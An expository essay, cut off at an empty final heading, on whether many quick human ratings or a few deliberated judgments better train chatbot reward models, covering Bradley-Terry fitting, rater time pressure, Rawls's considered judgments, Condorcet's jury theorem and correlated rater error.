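# Many quick ratings or few deliberated judgments as a basis for learning human values

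## Quick ratings, considered judgments and reward models

Companies that build AI chatbots pay people to judge the chatbots' answers, and they train later versions on those judgments. These workers, called raters, annotators or data workers, typically read a question and one or two machine-written answers, then record how good each answer is or which of the two is better. Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has thousands of contractors who help improve its models. Their judgments stand in for what people in general value in an answer.

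A budget for twenty paid hours of rating can cover 1,200 ratings at one minute each or 60 at twenty minutes each. The question is which set better reveals what people value. One argument for the quick ratings is that hurried people err in different directions, so the average of many ratings should be close to what the same people would judge on reflection. The objection is that hurry leads people to make the same mistakes, and averaging doesn't remove mistakes that everyone makes.

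A quick rating is a judgment someone makes under a time limit, a quota or an instruction to answer fast. A deliberated judgment is one made with time to read, check facts and reconsider. "Considered judgment" is a technical term from the philosopher John Rawls and does not mean the same as "deliberated judgment". Taking a long time to decide is not enough to make a judgment considered in his sense.

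### From preference label to reward model

Most chatbot ratings are comparisons. A developer has a model answer the same question twice, with enough randomness that the answers differ. A rater picks the better answer, and the recorded choice is called a preference label. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) collected such labels for long answers to deliberately hard questions about news stories, Wikipedia pages, Yelp reviews and research papers. They point out that one answer rarely beats the other in every respect, so the rater has to weigh one merit against another, and the label records only the final choice. When four raters judged the same 100 items, their agreement was 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

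Labels cover only the answers that somebody has read. To score new answers, developers train a reward model, a network that takes in a question and an answer and returns a single number. The standard way to fit it uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write *a* for the score of answer A and *b* for the score of answer B. Then

P(rater prefers A) = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)) = 1 / (1 + exp(*b* − *a*))

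The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, so equal scores give a probability of one half, and adding the same amount to both changes nothing. Fitting adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the rater's choice.

Suppose the network scores A at 1 and B at 0. The formula then gives a 0.73 chance that a rater prefers A. The network's penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. If eight of ten raters pick A, the average penalty is 0.51 at the current gap of 1. It reaches its minimum, 0.50, when the gap grows to ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, where the formula predicts exactly eight votes in ten for A. In practice a pair often gets a single label, and the network fits many thousands of pairs at once, so the score of one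 answer depends on how raters judged similar answers in other pairs.

The formula doesn't include how long each rater thought. If the ten raters had thirty seconds each, the fitted gap is 1.39, even if they would have split evenly after twenty minutes. A gap of zero would then match their deliberated view, but no one could tell that from the thirty-second labels.

Variants of the method share this feature. Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, also fit scores to comparisons, but with a different penalty (the hinge loss), which drops to zero once the preferred item scores at least 1 higher than the other. CH-Wang and colleagues use another family of methods, which skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the preferred and rejected answers. Developers who train a reward model then train the chatbot to write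 answers that score highly on it. Any fault in the labels can therefore affect the chatbot's behaviour, and researchers have found several.

### How long raters take

Few papers report rating times, and the reported times vary widely. Among the shortest are those from Minni and colleagues, who asked eight people to judge how well captions described images. Scoring one caption from 1 to 5 took 10.2 seconds on average, including reading. Choosing the better of two captions for the same image took 9.5 seconds, although it meant reading twice as much. The slowest participant averaged 18 seconds per score and the fastest just under 7.

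Stories take longer to compare. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology each compared 60 pairs of roughly 500-word stories, making six choices per pair. Their median times per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. To read both stories in 108 seconds, the fastest student would have had to read more than 550 words a minute, which is very fast, even with no time spent on the six choices. The researchers kept that student's data because the student was a professional reader and because dropping the data changed the overall results by at most 1.9 percentage points.

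CH-Wang and colleagues recorded 419 seconds per comparison of two long answers, after removing outliers such as coffee breaks. When raters also highlighted the passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons for each, the time rose only to 455 seconds. They suggest that raters already had to read everything and reason about it to make the plain comparison, so recording their reasons added little time. If this holds more widely, anyone already collecting seven-minute comparisons could also collect the reasons by adding about half a minute to each.

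All three groups were small, and these figures record how long people took rather than how long an employer allows. They also show that the time spent on a judgment is hard to interpret without knowing the task. Ten seconds was enough for captions. Any two of Minni's participants agreed 90% of the time when choosing between captions for the same image, and 95% of the time when the captions belonged to different images and usually differed a lot in quality. The story readers spent ten to forty times as long per pair, yet two readers agreed on which story they preferred overall only 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Both stories came from strong AI models and were close in quality. The study argues that its readers were attentive and simply weighed qualities such as empathy and engagement differently. If so, much of the disagreement reflects what they value, and more time would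 not necessarily remove it.

Commercial raters work under pressure that is mostly absent from the academic studies. The recent evidence comes from workers, and it describes this pressure better than it describes how long each rating takes. Salomons (2026), in *digital boss*, recounts a spell of online AI training work, including reviews of AI output, in which every task had a timer. If Salomons exceeded the expected time, the software could reassign the task to someone else. An earlier post by Salomons describes a productivity score that treated mouse movement as work. A few seconds of reading without moving the mouse counted against the score, and workers who scored below 65% risked restricted access to tasks. Salomons nudged the mouse while reading, and later avoided tasks with reading or video altogether. This is one person's account of one employer, but if the pattern is common, such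 a scheme both hurries readers and drives away the people who would have read most carefully.

A survey suggests that the complaint is not unusual. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the technology workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, reports on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States. Some of them receive an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of that group felt that the estimate is often too short for accurate work. Both organizations have a stake in the answer, and a worker's sense of being rushed is not a measured error rate, but the workers do know what they skip. The survey also found a median wage of $15 an hour. At that wage, a ten-second rating costs about 4 cents in pay and a 419-second comparison about $1.75. This difference accounts for most of the appeal of quick ratings.

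The best source for an actual number of minutes is an older one. OSNews' *Google’s AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they’re overworked* quotes a 2023 Bloomberg report on Google contractors, whose deadlines for auditing an answer could be as short as three minutes. The answers covered subjects from medication doses to state laws. Three minutes is plausible as reading time, since CH-Wang's raters spent about three and a half minutes per answer, but it leaves very little time to look up a dose.

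The industry buys slow work too. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"; 科技迷M, 2026) follows a worker called Katya at Mercor, which sells training data. On one project, several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask, then an ideal answer to each and a detailed list of criteria that an ideal answer has to meet. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result. Katya's next assignment was to grade chatbot conversations for tone and how well the chatbot followed instructions. So buyers can get either kind of labour from the same company.

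### Rawls on considered judgments

The argument for quick ratings appeals to what people would judge on reflection, and the best-known account of what that means comes from Rawls. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), he asked whether any reasonable method exists for settling conflicts between people's interests. He proposed collecting the moral judgments most likely to be correct and then searching for principles that would reproduce them. He faced a version of the buyer's problem, since he had to say whose judgments to collect and under what conditions.

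His judges need no special brilliance. They have normal intelligence, know the ordinary facts of the world and the particular facts of the case, keep an open mind, try to allow for their own biases, and can imagine what is at stake for people unlike themselves. Even a competent judge's verdict counts as considered only if it meets seven conditions:

1. The judge will not suffer for deciding one way rather than the other.
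2. The judge does not stand to gain personally from the decision.
3. The case involves a real conflict of interests, and preferably a familiar one of no special difficulty.
4. A careful inquiry into the facts comes first, and everyone concerned has a fair chance to state their side.
5. The judge feels certain of the verdict.
6. The verdict is stable: competent judges at other times and places decide similar cases the same way.
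7. The verdict is intuitive, in the sense that the judge does not reach it by consciously and systematically applying ethical principles.

The fourth condition is the one that a time limit can keep raters from meeting. Rawls's reason for it is that, without the relevant facts, a just decision comes about "only by chance". A rater who has three minutes to rate an answer about state law, and does not already know that law, fails the condition however fair-minded they are.

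The seventh condition is that the judgment be intuitive, by which Rawls meant that the person did not consciously derive it from ethical theory. He wanted to use considered judgments to test principles, and a judgment derived from a principle cannot test it without circularity. Such a judgment need not be impulsive and may follow a thorough inquiry, reflection on what each decision would lead to, and even the use of a common-sense rule such as keeping promises. A rater who spends an hour deriving the answer from utilitarianism has therefore deliberated without making a considered judgment in the 1951 sense. A rater who scores the ethics of an answer by working through an employer's written principles is in much the same position, because the label then mostly repeats the principles.

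It also follows that a considered judgment can be quick. Rawls preferred familiar cases because people have already had an opportunity to reflect on them. Someone who has thought for years about whether to tell a dying relative the truth may need only ten seconds to judge a chatbot's advice on it. People can answer an unfamiliar question just as quickly without having reflected on it, so researchers can't tell from response times alone whether a judgment was considered.

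Stability raises a different difficulty, this time for the buyer who prefers a few slow judgments. One person's verdict cannot show that it is stable. Somebody has to put similar cases to other competent judges, or to the same judge on another day, and each repetition uses up paid hours. The story readers illustrate the problem: several took five minutes or more over a pair and still agreed at close to chance. (Taste in fiction is not justice, and Rawls was writing about justice. A good deal of what raters judge, such as tone or the quality of a summary, involves no conflict of interests at all, so his conditions fit only part of their work.)

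In section 9 of the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) defines considered judgments more loosely, as those people make "under conditions favorable to the exercise of the sense of justice", where the usual excuses for a mistake do not apply. The person has the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide correctly. Rawls does not repeat here the demand that judgments be intuitive. He also concedes that considered judgments can still contain distortions, and that a person may revise them after weighing rival principles, a process whose end point he calls reflective equilibrium. Whether such further reflection improves judgments is a separate and disputed question.

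A short deadline clearly reduces a rater's opportunity to decide correctly. But the same passage from Rawls also excludes judgments made with hesitation or little confidence, as his fifth condition did in 1951, and extra time can produce such judgments. Someone who feels sure after thirty seconds may be torn after spending twenty minutes on both sides of a hard case. Rawls's test could then exclude the second judgment, even though it costs more to collect.

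## What averaging cancels and what it leaves

The case for buying many quick ratings is mathematical. Part of it dates from 1785, when Condorcet proved that a majority of mediocre voters can be almost certain to reach the right verdict. A preference label is a vote between two answers, so his theorem applies when its premises hold. A similar result about averages applies to scores on a scale. Both results depend heavily on the raters' errors being independent.

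### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), by the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, sets out the theorem in modern form. It has four premises:

1. There are two options.
2. One of them is right, and how people vote has no effect on which one it is.
3. Every voter has the same probability *p* of picking the right option, and *p* is more than one half.
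4. The votes are independent, so learning that one voter was right doesn't change the odds that another was.

Under these premises, a majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, approaching certainty (the theorem uses odd numbers of voters to avoid ties). Dietrich and Spiekermann compare the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. A coin that lands heads 65% of the time will show more tails than heads in nearly a quarter of runs of five tosses, but almost never in a run of five hundred.

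The exact chance for *n* voters is the sum of the probabilities of all the outcomes in which more than half of them are right:

P(majority right) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), for *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick which *k* of the *n* voters are right. Take three voters who are each right 65% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.65³, or 0.275, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.65² × 0.35, or 0.444. A majority is therefore right 72% of the time. Larger groups do better:

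| Voters, each right 65% of the time | Majority right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% |
| 3 | 71.8% |
| 5 | 76.5% |
| 9 | 82.8% |
| 15 | 88.7% |
| 17 | 90.1% |

So seventeen such voters match one judge who is right 90% of the time. If the voters take one minute each and the judge takes twenty, the voters take slightly less time in total. But if people are right only 55% of the time after a minute's thought, it takes more than 160 of them to match the same judge.

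The theorem assumes that one option is right, which is less clear for values than for facts. A chatbot's answer about a medication dose is right or wrong, but there may be no such fact about a short story, and the encyclopedia entry allows that judgments of taste may only express desires. The theorem requires only that something fix the right answer before the vote. What people would judge on reflection could do this, even if no answer is right apart from people's attitudes.

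### Splitting the time between voters

Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, study almost the same choice the buyer faces. They imagine a committee whose fixed salary budget can pay for one member who gets all the time or *n* members who each get 1/*n* of it. Each voter starts with a 50% chance of being right and improves by studying the question. For most of the analysis, they assume that correlations between votes are negligible.

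Arrhenius and Markström first assume that accuracy rises linearly with time, in which case a single judge does better than a group that splits the time. If each minute adds 15 percentage points to a starting accuracy of 50%, one judge is right 95% of the time after three minutes. Three judges with a minute each are right 65% of the time individually and 72% of the time by majority vote. For judges who are only slightly better than chance, a majority vote multiplies their edge over chance by roughly 0.8 times the square root of *n*, but splitting the time divides that edge by *n*, so the split loses more accuracy than the vote recovers. They conclude that a bigger crowd isn't enough by itself and that its members would have to learn faster by working together, which raters who work alone can't do.

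The result changes if people stop improving. In another example, nobody can be right more than two thirds of the time, however long they study. Given enough total time, a single voter reaches only 67%, while a majority of three reaches 74%. The seventeen voters in the table also benefit because accuracy rises more slowly as a person spends more time. The first minute takes a person from 50% to 65%, and the next nineteen add only 25 points. How real raters improve with time is an empirical question.

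### Shared and private error in an average

Many raters give scores instead of votes, and with scores it is easier to see what averaging removes. Suppose an answer deserves the score *t*. Rater *i*, working under some particular conditions such as a two-minute limit, gives it the score

*x*ᵢ = *t* + *s* + *e*ᵢ

where *s* is the shared error, which everyone working under those conditions makes on this item, and *e*ᵢ is rater *i*'s private error. Private errors average out to zero over many raters, and they have no connection with one another or with *s*. The average of *n* scores is then

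average = *t* + *s* + (*e*₁ + … + *e*ₙ)/*n*

To see how far this average typically falls from *t*, subtract *t*, square what is left, and take the mean over many items and raters. Squaring produces products such as *s* × *e*₁ and *e*₁ × *e*₂, but those average to zero because the private errors are as often too high as too low. Only the squares survive. Write *S* for the mean square of the shared error and *V* for the mean square of one rater's private error. Then

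mean squared error = *S* + *V*/*n*

Doubling the number of raters halves the private part and leaves the shared part unchanged. For example, an answer might deserve a 6 out of 10 because it contains an invented date. If hurried raters miss the mistake and their scores scatter around 7, a thousand more hurried raters will produce an average very close to 7. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) reaches the same result for panels of equally good experts, where correlation between the experts causes a loss that stays constant as more are added.

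The scatter among the scores is evidence only about *V*. The shared error moves every score on an item by the same amount, so thirty scores clustered tightly around 7 look the same whether the answer deserves a 7 or a 6. Estimating *S* requires comparing the average with an outside standard, such as a known right answer or a set of deliberated judgments.

Votes have the same weakness. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that a unanimous panel looks the same to the person consulting it whether all its members are right or all are wrong. If five independent voters are each right 65% of the time and they all agree, the verdict is right with probability 0.96. If they tend to make the same mistakes, unanimity is weaker evidence, but the person consulting them can't detect this from the five votes alone.

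Some shared errors are harmless. If every rater scores every answer one point too high, comparisons between answers don't change. Shared errors do damage when they vary from answer to answer, particularly if they follow a feature of the answers that a reward model can learn. The equation also treats every departure from *t* as a mistake, although some raters disagree because they value different things.

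### The effective number of raters

The same equation tells a buyer how many independent raters a correlated group is worth. If shared errors average zero across items, the correlation between two raters' errors is the shared fraction of the total:

*r* = *S*/(*S* + *V*)

In these terms the error of the average is (*S* + *V*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. If *m* raters had the same individual accuracy but were fully independent, the error of their average would be (*S* + *V*)/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of raters:

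*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, did this kind of analysis for a decision maker who consults several experts. According to Broomell and Budescu (2009) in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Clemen and Winkler calculated the decision maker's remaining error after hearing from a number of equally correlated experts, then solved for the number of independent experts that would leave the same error.

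As *n* grows, *m* approaches 1/*r* but never exceeds it. With a correlation of 0.10, the limit is ten independent raters. Ten raters are then equivalent to 5.3 independent ones, a hundred to 9.2, and a thousand to 9.9. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) finds the same limit for experts who state probabilities instead of scores. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, called Clemen and Winkler's finding surprising, since one more correlated expert usually adds very little. With a correlation of 0.125, the thirty-first rater costs as much as the first but adds only 0.04 of an independent rater.

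The shortfall can be large in practice. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine AI models that judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On the main dataset their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right on 72% of items, compared with about 94% if their errors had been independent. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with the roughly 0.02% that Kohli calculates for independent judges. Human raters may be less alike than these models. Kohli also treated the majority view of a hundred human annotators as the right answer, which is reasonable for testing machines but can't detect a mistake that most of the annotators made.

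### Sixty minutes on one item

The effective number is a poor guide for choosing between quick and slow raters, as an example with invented but plausible numbers shows. A buyer can pay for sixty minutes of rating on one item, scored on a ten-point scale. That is enough for either thirty two-minute ratings or three twenty-minute judgments. A two-minute rating has a private error of 3.5 squared points and a shared error of 0.5. A twenty-minute judgment has a private error of 0.9 and a shared error of 0.1.

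Without the shared errors, the average of the quick ratings is more accurate. Its error is 3.5/30, or 0.12, compared with 0.9/3, or 0.30, for the deliberated judgments. This is the basic argument for quick ratings. Each has nearly four times the error of a deliberated judgment, but having ten times as many of them more than makes up for it.

Including the shared errors reverses the result: the quick average has an error of 0.5 + 0.12 = 0.62, and the deliberated average has an error of 0.1 + 0.30 = 0.40. The quick average is less accurate although the two groups have similar correlations, 0.125 for the quick raters and 0.10 for the slow ones, and the quick group has the larger effective number of independent raters, 6.5 against 2.5.

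This happens because the effective number counts raters of the same kind. The thirty quick ratings are equivalent to 6.5 independent quick raters, each with a total error of 4.0, while the three slow judgments are equivalent to 2.5 independent slow raters, each with a total error of 1.0. Dividing total error by effective number gives 0.62 for the quick ratings and 0.40 for the slow judgments.

A buyer who knew only the correlation could therefore choose wrongly. If both errors of the two-minute ratings were half as large, 1.75 private and 0.25 shared, the correlation would still be 0.125, but the error of the average would drop to 0.31 and the quick ratings would be the better choice. With the private error back at 3.5, they would be the better choice as long as their shared error stayed below 0.28, which corresponds to a typical shared miss of about half a point on the ten-point scale.

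The amount of money matters too. With the original figures, the comparison comes out like this:

| Paid minutes on the item | Error of the average, two-minute ratings | Error of the average, twenty-minute judgments |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.85 (10 ratings) | 1.00 (1 judgment) |
| 40 | 0.68 (20 ratings) | 0.55 (2 judgments) |
| 60 | 0.62 (30 ratings) | 0.40 (3 judgments) |
| 120 | 0.56 (60 ratings) | 0.25 (6 judgments) |
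| No limit | 0.50 | 0.10 |

At twenty minutes the quick ratings are still more accurate, because a single deliberated judgment includes all of one person's private error. From forty minutes on they are less accurate, and the relative gap widens with more time. Averaging more two-minute ratings can't reduce the error below 0.50, while three deliberated judgments are enough to do so.

The example assumes that hurry increases shared error, so it is not evidence that it does. Someone who thinks hurry only makes people more erratic would give both groups a shared error of 0.1. The quick ratings would then have the lower error at sixty minutes, 0.22 against 0.40. Both sides can accept the equation, but they disagree about how much *S* grows when people have less time.

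### Items on which most voters are wrong

Shared error has a more drastic effect when people vote between two options. Condorcet assumed that voters are right more often than not, but this may be true on average and still false for particular items. Suppose quick voters are right 70% of the time on four fifths of the items and 40% of the time on the remaining fifth, perhaps because those answers contain a persuasive mistake. Their average accuracy is then 64%, and a buyer who uses that figure in the binomial sum will expect a large crowd to be almost infallible.

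An unlimited crowd gets 80% of the items right, because the majority is almost certain to be right on four fifths of them and wrong on the other fifth, the misleading items. The crowd's accuracy peaks at about 82% with thirty-one voters, then falls back towards 80% as extra votes add more errors on the misleading items than they remove on the others. A single judge who is right 85% of the time therefore beats a crowd of any size.

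Keeping raters apart doesn't make their ratings independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann stress that people who never influence one another can still cast correlated votes, because the same causes act on all of them. They list shared evidence, concepts and methods, and surroundings such as noise or heat. A deadline that every rater works under seems to be another such cause.

They also describe a way to restore independence by considering the votes *given* the particulars of the problem. Once an item and its misleading passage are fixed, one rater's mistake no longer gives information about what the others saw, and their votes can be independent again. As the description includes more particulars, independence becomes more plausible, but it also becomes more certain that some of the problems it picks out are ones that most people get wrong. With a vague description, voters are competent on average,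 but their votes are correlated. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that in realistic cases independence and competence almost never hold together.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove a theorem with weaker assumptions. Voters must be independent given the problem, and, across problems, their accuracy must be any given amount above one half at least as often as it is the same amount below. They conclude that "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups", because accuracy rises with group size towards a limit short of certainty. That limit is the share of problems on which people tend to be right, plus half the share on which they do no better than chance.

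That is a fair reply to the claim that crowds are useless when errors are shared, but it doesn't help the buyer much. The theorem compares large and small groups whose members are equally good, and the buyer has to choose between a large group of hurried people and a small group of unhurried ones. The guarantee that accuracy rises steadily with group size can also fail. In the example above, voters are right 40% of the time on a fifth of the items but never exactly 60% of the time on any, which breaks the theorem's condition and explains why accuracy peaks and then falls.

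### Majorities under moderate correlation

A more general defence of majorities comes from Ladha, who proved in 1992 that full independence isn't necessary. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes the result as a set of conditions, in terms of average competence and overall dependence, under which a majority still does better than the average voter. Arrhenius and Markström state it as a lower bound. For voters who are equally good and equally correlated, the bound can be written with the effective number *m*:

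P(majority right) ≥ (*p* − ½)²/((*p* − ½)² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*)

If voters are right 65% of the time and their votes have a correlation of 0.02, an unlimited crowd is equivalent to fifty independent voters, and its majority is right at least 83% of the time, whatever causes the correlation. With a correlation of 0.10, the guarantee falls to just under 50%, which is too low to be useful. These are worst-case figures, and real majorities often do much better. Ladha's result also shows that negative correlations, where one person's mistake makes another's less likely, help the majority, so recruiting raters who make different kinds of mistakes can improve the result.

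How far a crowd's accuracy exceeds the worst case depends on why its members' votes are correlated. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* reports Kaniovski's 2010 result that groups with the same competence and the same pairwise correlations can have very different majority accuracies. Three patterns of error illustrate this. In all three, voters are right 64% of the time on average, and any two votes have a correlation of 0.0625.

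| Pattern | How often a voter is right | Unlimited crowd right |
|---|---|---|
| Some items are harder than others | 76% on half the items, 52% on the other half | 100% |
| A minority of items is misleading | 70% on four fifths, 40% on one fifth | 80% |
| Voters sometimes use a common rule of thumb | 73% when the rule is right, 48% when it is wrong | 64% |

The rule-of-thumb pattern is a version of the opinion-leader model, in which each voter follows a common source with some fixed probability and otherwise decides alone. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, shows that if the source is right as often as the voters are, the correlation between two votes equals the square of that probability. A correlation of 0.0625 therefore means that people follow the source a quarter of the time. Even that is enough to make the majority of an unlimited crowd wrong whenever the source is wrong, so the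 crowd does no better than a single voter.

So the judge who is right 85% of the time beats the crowd in two of these patterns. In the pattern with harder and easier items, the crowd overtakes the judge at about 170 voters. A buyer who measured only average accuracy and average correlation couldn't tell the three patterns apart. To find out whether the majority is reliably wrong on some items, the buyer needs item-by-item results on items with known answers.

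### Why early answers lean on common evidence

So far the argument has taken shared error as given. Stickler, Ott and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of correlated information on pioneering decisions*, describe one way it could be concentrated in fast answers even if nobody is careless. In their model, each member of a group of ideal reasoners chooses between two hypotheses. Each gathers noisy observations one at a time, keeps a running total of the evidence for and against, and decides when the total reaches a fixed threshold. The reasoners never communicate. At each step, they all receive the same observation with probability *c*. Otherwise each receives a separate one.

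Every member of the group needs equally strong evidence to decide and is equally confident when deciding. If all the evidence is private, the order of the decisions does not affect their accuracy. But if some of it is shared, the first person to decide is less accurate than someone working alone, and accuracy rises almost steadily from the early deciders to the late ones. The early ones can be less accurate by as much as 20%. The first decider loses the most accuracy when about half the observations are shared, and loses more in larger groups.

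The simplest case that Stickler and colleagues solve has two people and a threshold of two. Each observation points to the truth 73% of the time, and a person decides once one side is two observations ahead. Suppose both people see a misleading common observation, and then each gets a private one. If the first person's private observation is also misleading, that person immediately makes the wrong decision. The second person's private observation is probably correct, which would cancel the common one and leave that person undecided. When the common observation is correct, the private ones usually agree with it and both people decide together. A wrong decision is therefore more likely than a right one to be made while the other person is still undecided. With half the evidence common, their formula implies that the first decider is right 86% of the time, compared with 88% for a person working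 alone.

Two percentage points is a small loss, but larger groups lose more, and in the model a majority vote among the early deciders helps only a little. Stickler and colleagues found that the majority of the first fifth of the group to decide was only modestly more accurate than the very first decider. Even with fairly little common evidence, it could be less accurate than one member picked at random. The early deciders have mostly relied on the same observations, so if those were misleading, they are wrong together. Weighting the decisions by their order can do better.

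A labelling platform that offers an item to many people and closes it after the first few ratings may collect the answers that depend most on whatever everyone notices first. Stickler and colleagues point out, however, that if some people have better information than others, the best informed tend to decide early, so early decisions can be more accurate. For example, a rater who knows the subject well might answer in ten seconds.

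The model does not directly cover deadlines, because its reasoners choose when to stop. A time limit stops people whether or not they have reached their threshold, including those who would have gone on to find the evidence against the first impression.

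## Errors under time pressure on questions with known answers

When the right answer is known, researchers can measure shared error directly. They ask hurried and unhurried people the same questions, average each group's answers, and check how far each average is from the right answer. If hurry adds only errors that differ between people and cancel out in the average, a large hurried group should be about as accurate as a large unhurried one.

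### Fast and slow crowds on three tasks

Keck and Tang (2020), in *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*, compared quick and deliberated answers three times. In Study 1, 152 people each guessed the dates of 40 historical events. The intuitive group had 7 seconds per question and instructions to go with their intuition and avoid conscious thought. The analytical group had unlimited time and instructions to think carefully about their reasons and ignore gut feelings. A control group had unlimited time and neither set of instructions. Keck and Tang then drew thousands of random crowds from each group, averaged each crowd's guesses and measured how far the averages were from the true dates. They also built mixed crowds, half intuitive and half analytical.

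In Study 2, 98 people estimated the chances of a win, a draw and a loss for the 48 group matches of the 2018 football World Cup. The intuitive group had 10 seconds per match. Because the true probabilities are unknown, Keck and Tang used those implied by bookmakers' odds as the standard. In Study 3, 3,695 people each estimated the weight of one person from a photograph, under the same conditions as in Study 1.

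| Average error | Fast, intuitive | Unhurried, analytical | Unhurried, no instructions | Half intuitive, half analytical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates (years), 1 person | 203 | 190 | 186 | – |
| Dates (years), crowd of 48 | 82 | 88 | 79 | 52 |
| Football (percentage points), 1 person | 18.9 | 21.0 | 17.8 | – |
| Football (percentage points), crowd of 31 | 14.3 | 15.9 | 15.7 | 10.5 |
| Weights (pounds), 1 person | 39.5 | 31.6 | 33.6 | – |
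| Weights (pounds), crowd of 30 | 33.5 | 27.2 | 28.8 | 19.8 |

When estimating dates, the intuitive judges were slightly less accurate than the analytical ones individually but slightly more accurate as a crowd. The argument for quick ratings predicts this pattern, but the differences are small compared with the uncertainty. The 95% interval runs from 60 to 104 years for the intuitive crowd and from 62 to 114 for the analytical one. In the football study, the intuitive crowd was again slightly closer to the standard, but the two crowds tied when Keck and Tang scored the forecasts against the actual results.

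For body weights, by contrast, the analytical crowd was more accurate, with an error of 27 pounds against the intuitive crowd's 33. Going from 20 people to 30 improved either average by only about a tenth of a pound, so averaging over 30 people had already removed nearly all the private error it could. The six-pound gap is therefore almost entirely shared error, though its exact size is uncertain because the intervals for the two crowds overlap.

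Keck and Tang also measured how strongly two judges' errors were correlated across questions. On dates the correlation was 0.07 between intuitive judges and 0.18 between analytical ones. The effective number of raters can't exceed one divided by the correlation, so even an unlimited crowd would be worth about 14 independent judges in the first case and 5.6 in the second. For football the correlations were 0.83 and 0.79, which puts the limits at 1.2 and 1.3. (Each person in Study 3 judged only one photograph, so it yielded no such figures.)

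The intuitive judges were probably less independent than their correlation of 0.07 suggests. With that correlation, 48 of them should be equivalent to 11 independent judges, and their average should be off by roughly 203/√11, or 61 years, but it was off by 82. The same rough calculation for the analytical crowd gives 84 years, close to the actual 88. One possible reason for the intuitive crowd's larger error is that a correlation across questions leaves out any error that is the same on every question. If hurried people date everything forty years too early, their average will be forty years too early as well, but the correlation will not change.

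The mixed crowds were the most accurate in all three studies, by a wide margin. If the fast and slow halves had always erred in the same direction, a mixed crowd's error on weights would have been about 30 pounds, midway between the two. It was 20, so on many photographs one half must have guessed too high on average and the other too low. That is surprising for people looking at the same pictures, and a buyer would want to see it replicated. If it holds up, replacing half of a slow crowd with fast judges would make the result cheaper and more accurate. Instead of simply averaging the two halves, a buyer can also use a few slow answers to learn how to correct the fast ones.

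### The deadline and the instruction

In all three studies, the intuitive group had both a time limit and an instruction to use intuition, so the results can't show which of the two mattered. A company that sets a timer doesn't usually tell its raters to rely on intuition. It also doesn't usually tell unhurried raters to distrust their first impressions, so the control group is the more natural comparison. Compared with that group, the intuitive crowd did slightly worse on dates, better on football and worse on weights.

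Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, varied the instruction without setting a deadline. Their 128 participants made 60 choices between two stocks, using predictions from four experts whose past accuracy appeared on the screen. Those told to decide quickly and intuitively took 5.6 seconds on average and made the statistically best choice 87% of the time, compared with 9.2 seconds and 91% for those told to reflect. They also fitted several models to each person's choices, response times and confidence, and found no sign that the two groups used different strategies. If hurried people use the same method but make mistakes more often, much of the extra error could be private to each person. However, the accuracy figures don't show whether people made mistakes on the same choices, and all the evidence in this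 task was visible from the start.

In *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* (2024), Kolvoort, Fisher and colleagues varied only the time limit. Participants learned how three things affect one another (interest rates, trade deficits and retirement savings, for example), then estimated probabilities with 6, 9 or 20 seconds per question. The main analysis of the first experiment covers 26 people. It excludes another 15 whose average error was larger than if they had always answered 50%. The average error was 12.6 percentage points with 20 seconds and 14.5 with 6 seconds.

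Part of this increase was shared across people. On questions with incomplete or conflicting evidence, answers were too close to 50% by 5.0 points when people had 20 seconds and by 6.4 points when they had 6. Kolvoort and colleagues suggest that people who feel unsure guess near the middle of the scale. Averaging doesn't cancel the errors in such guesses, because they all err toward the middle. If the right answer is 90% and a tenth of the crowd says 50%, the average falls to 86%, and adding people doesn't raise it.

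Two other mistakes were just as large with 20 seconds as with 6. One concerns what psychologists call explaining away. Suppose a friend has a headache that only drinking or flu could have caused. Learning that the friend drank nothing makes flu certain. In the equivalent question, people's estimates should have risen by 29 points but rose by only half a point. People shared this error, and hurry didn't cause it. The experiment can't show whether twenty minutes would have corrected it.

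### Fast labels for pictures and short texts

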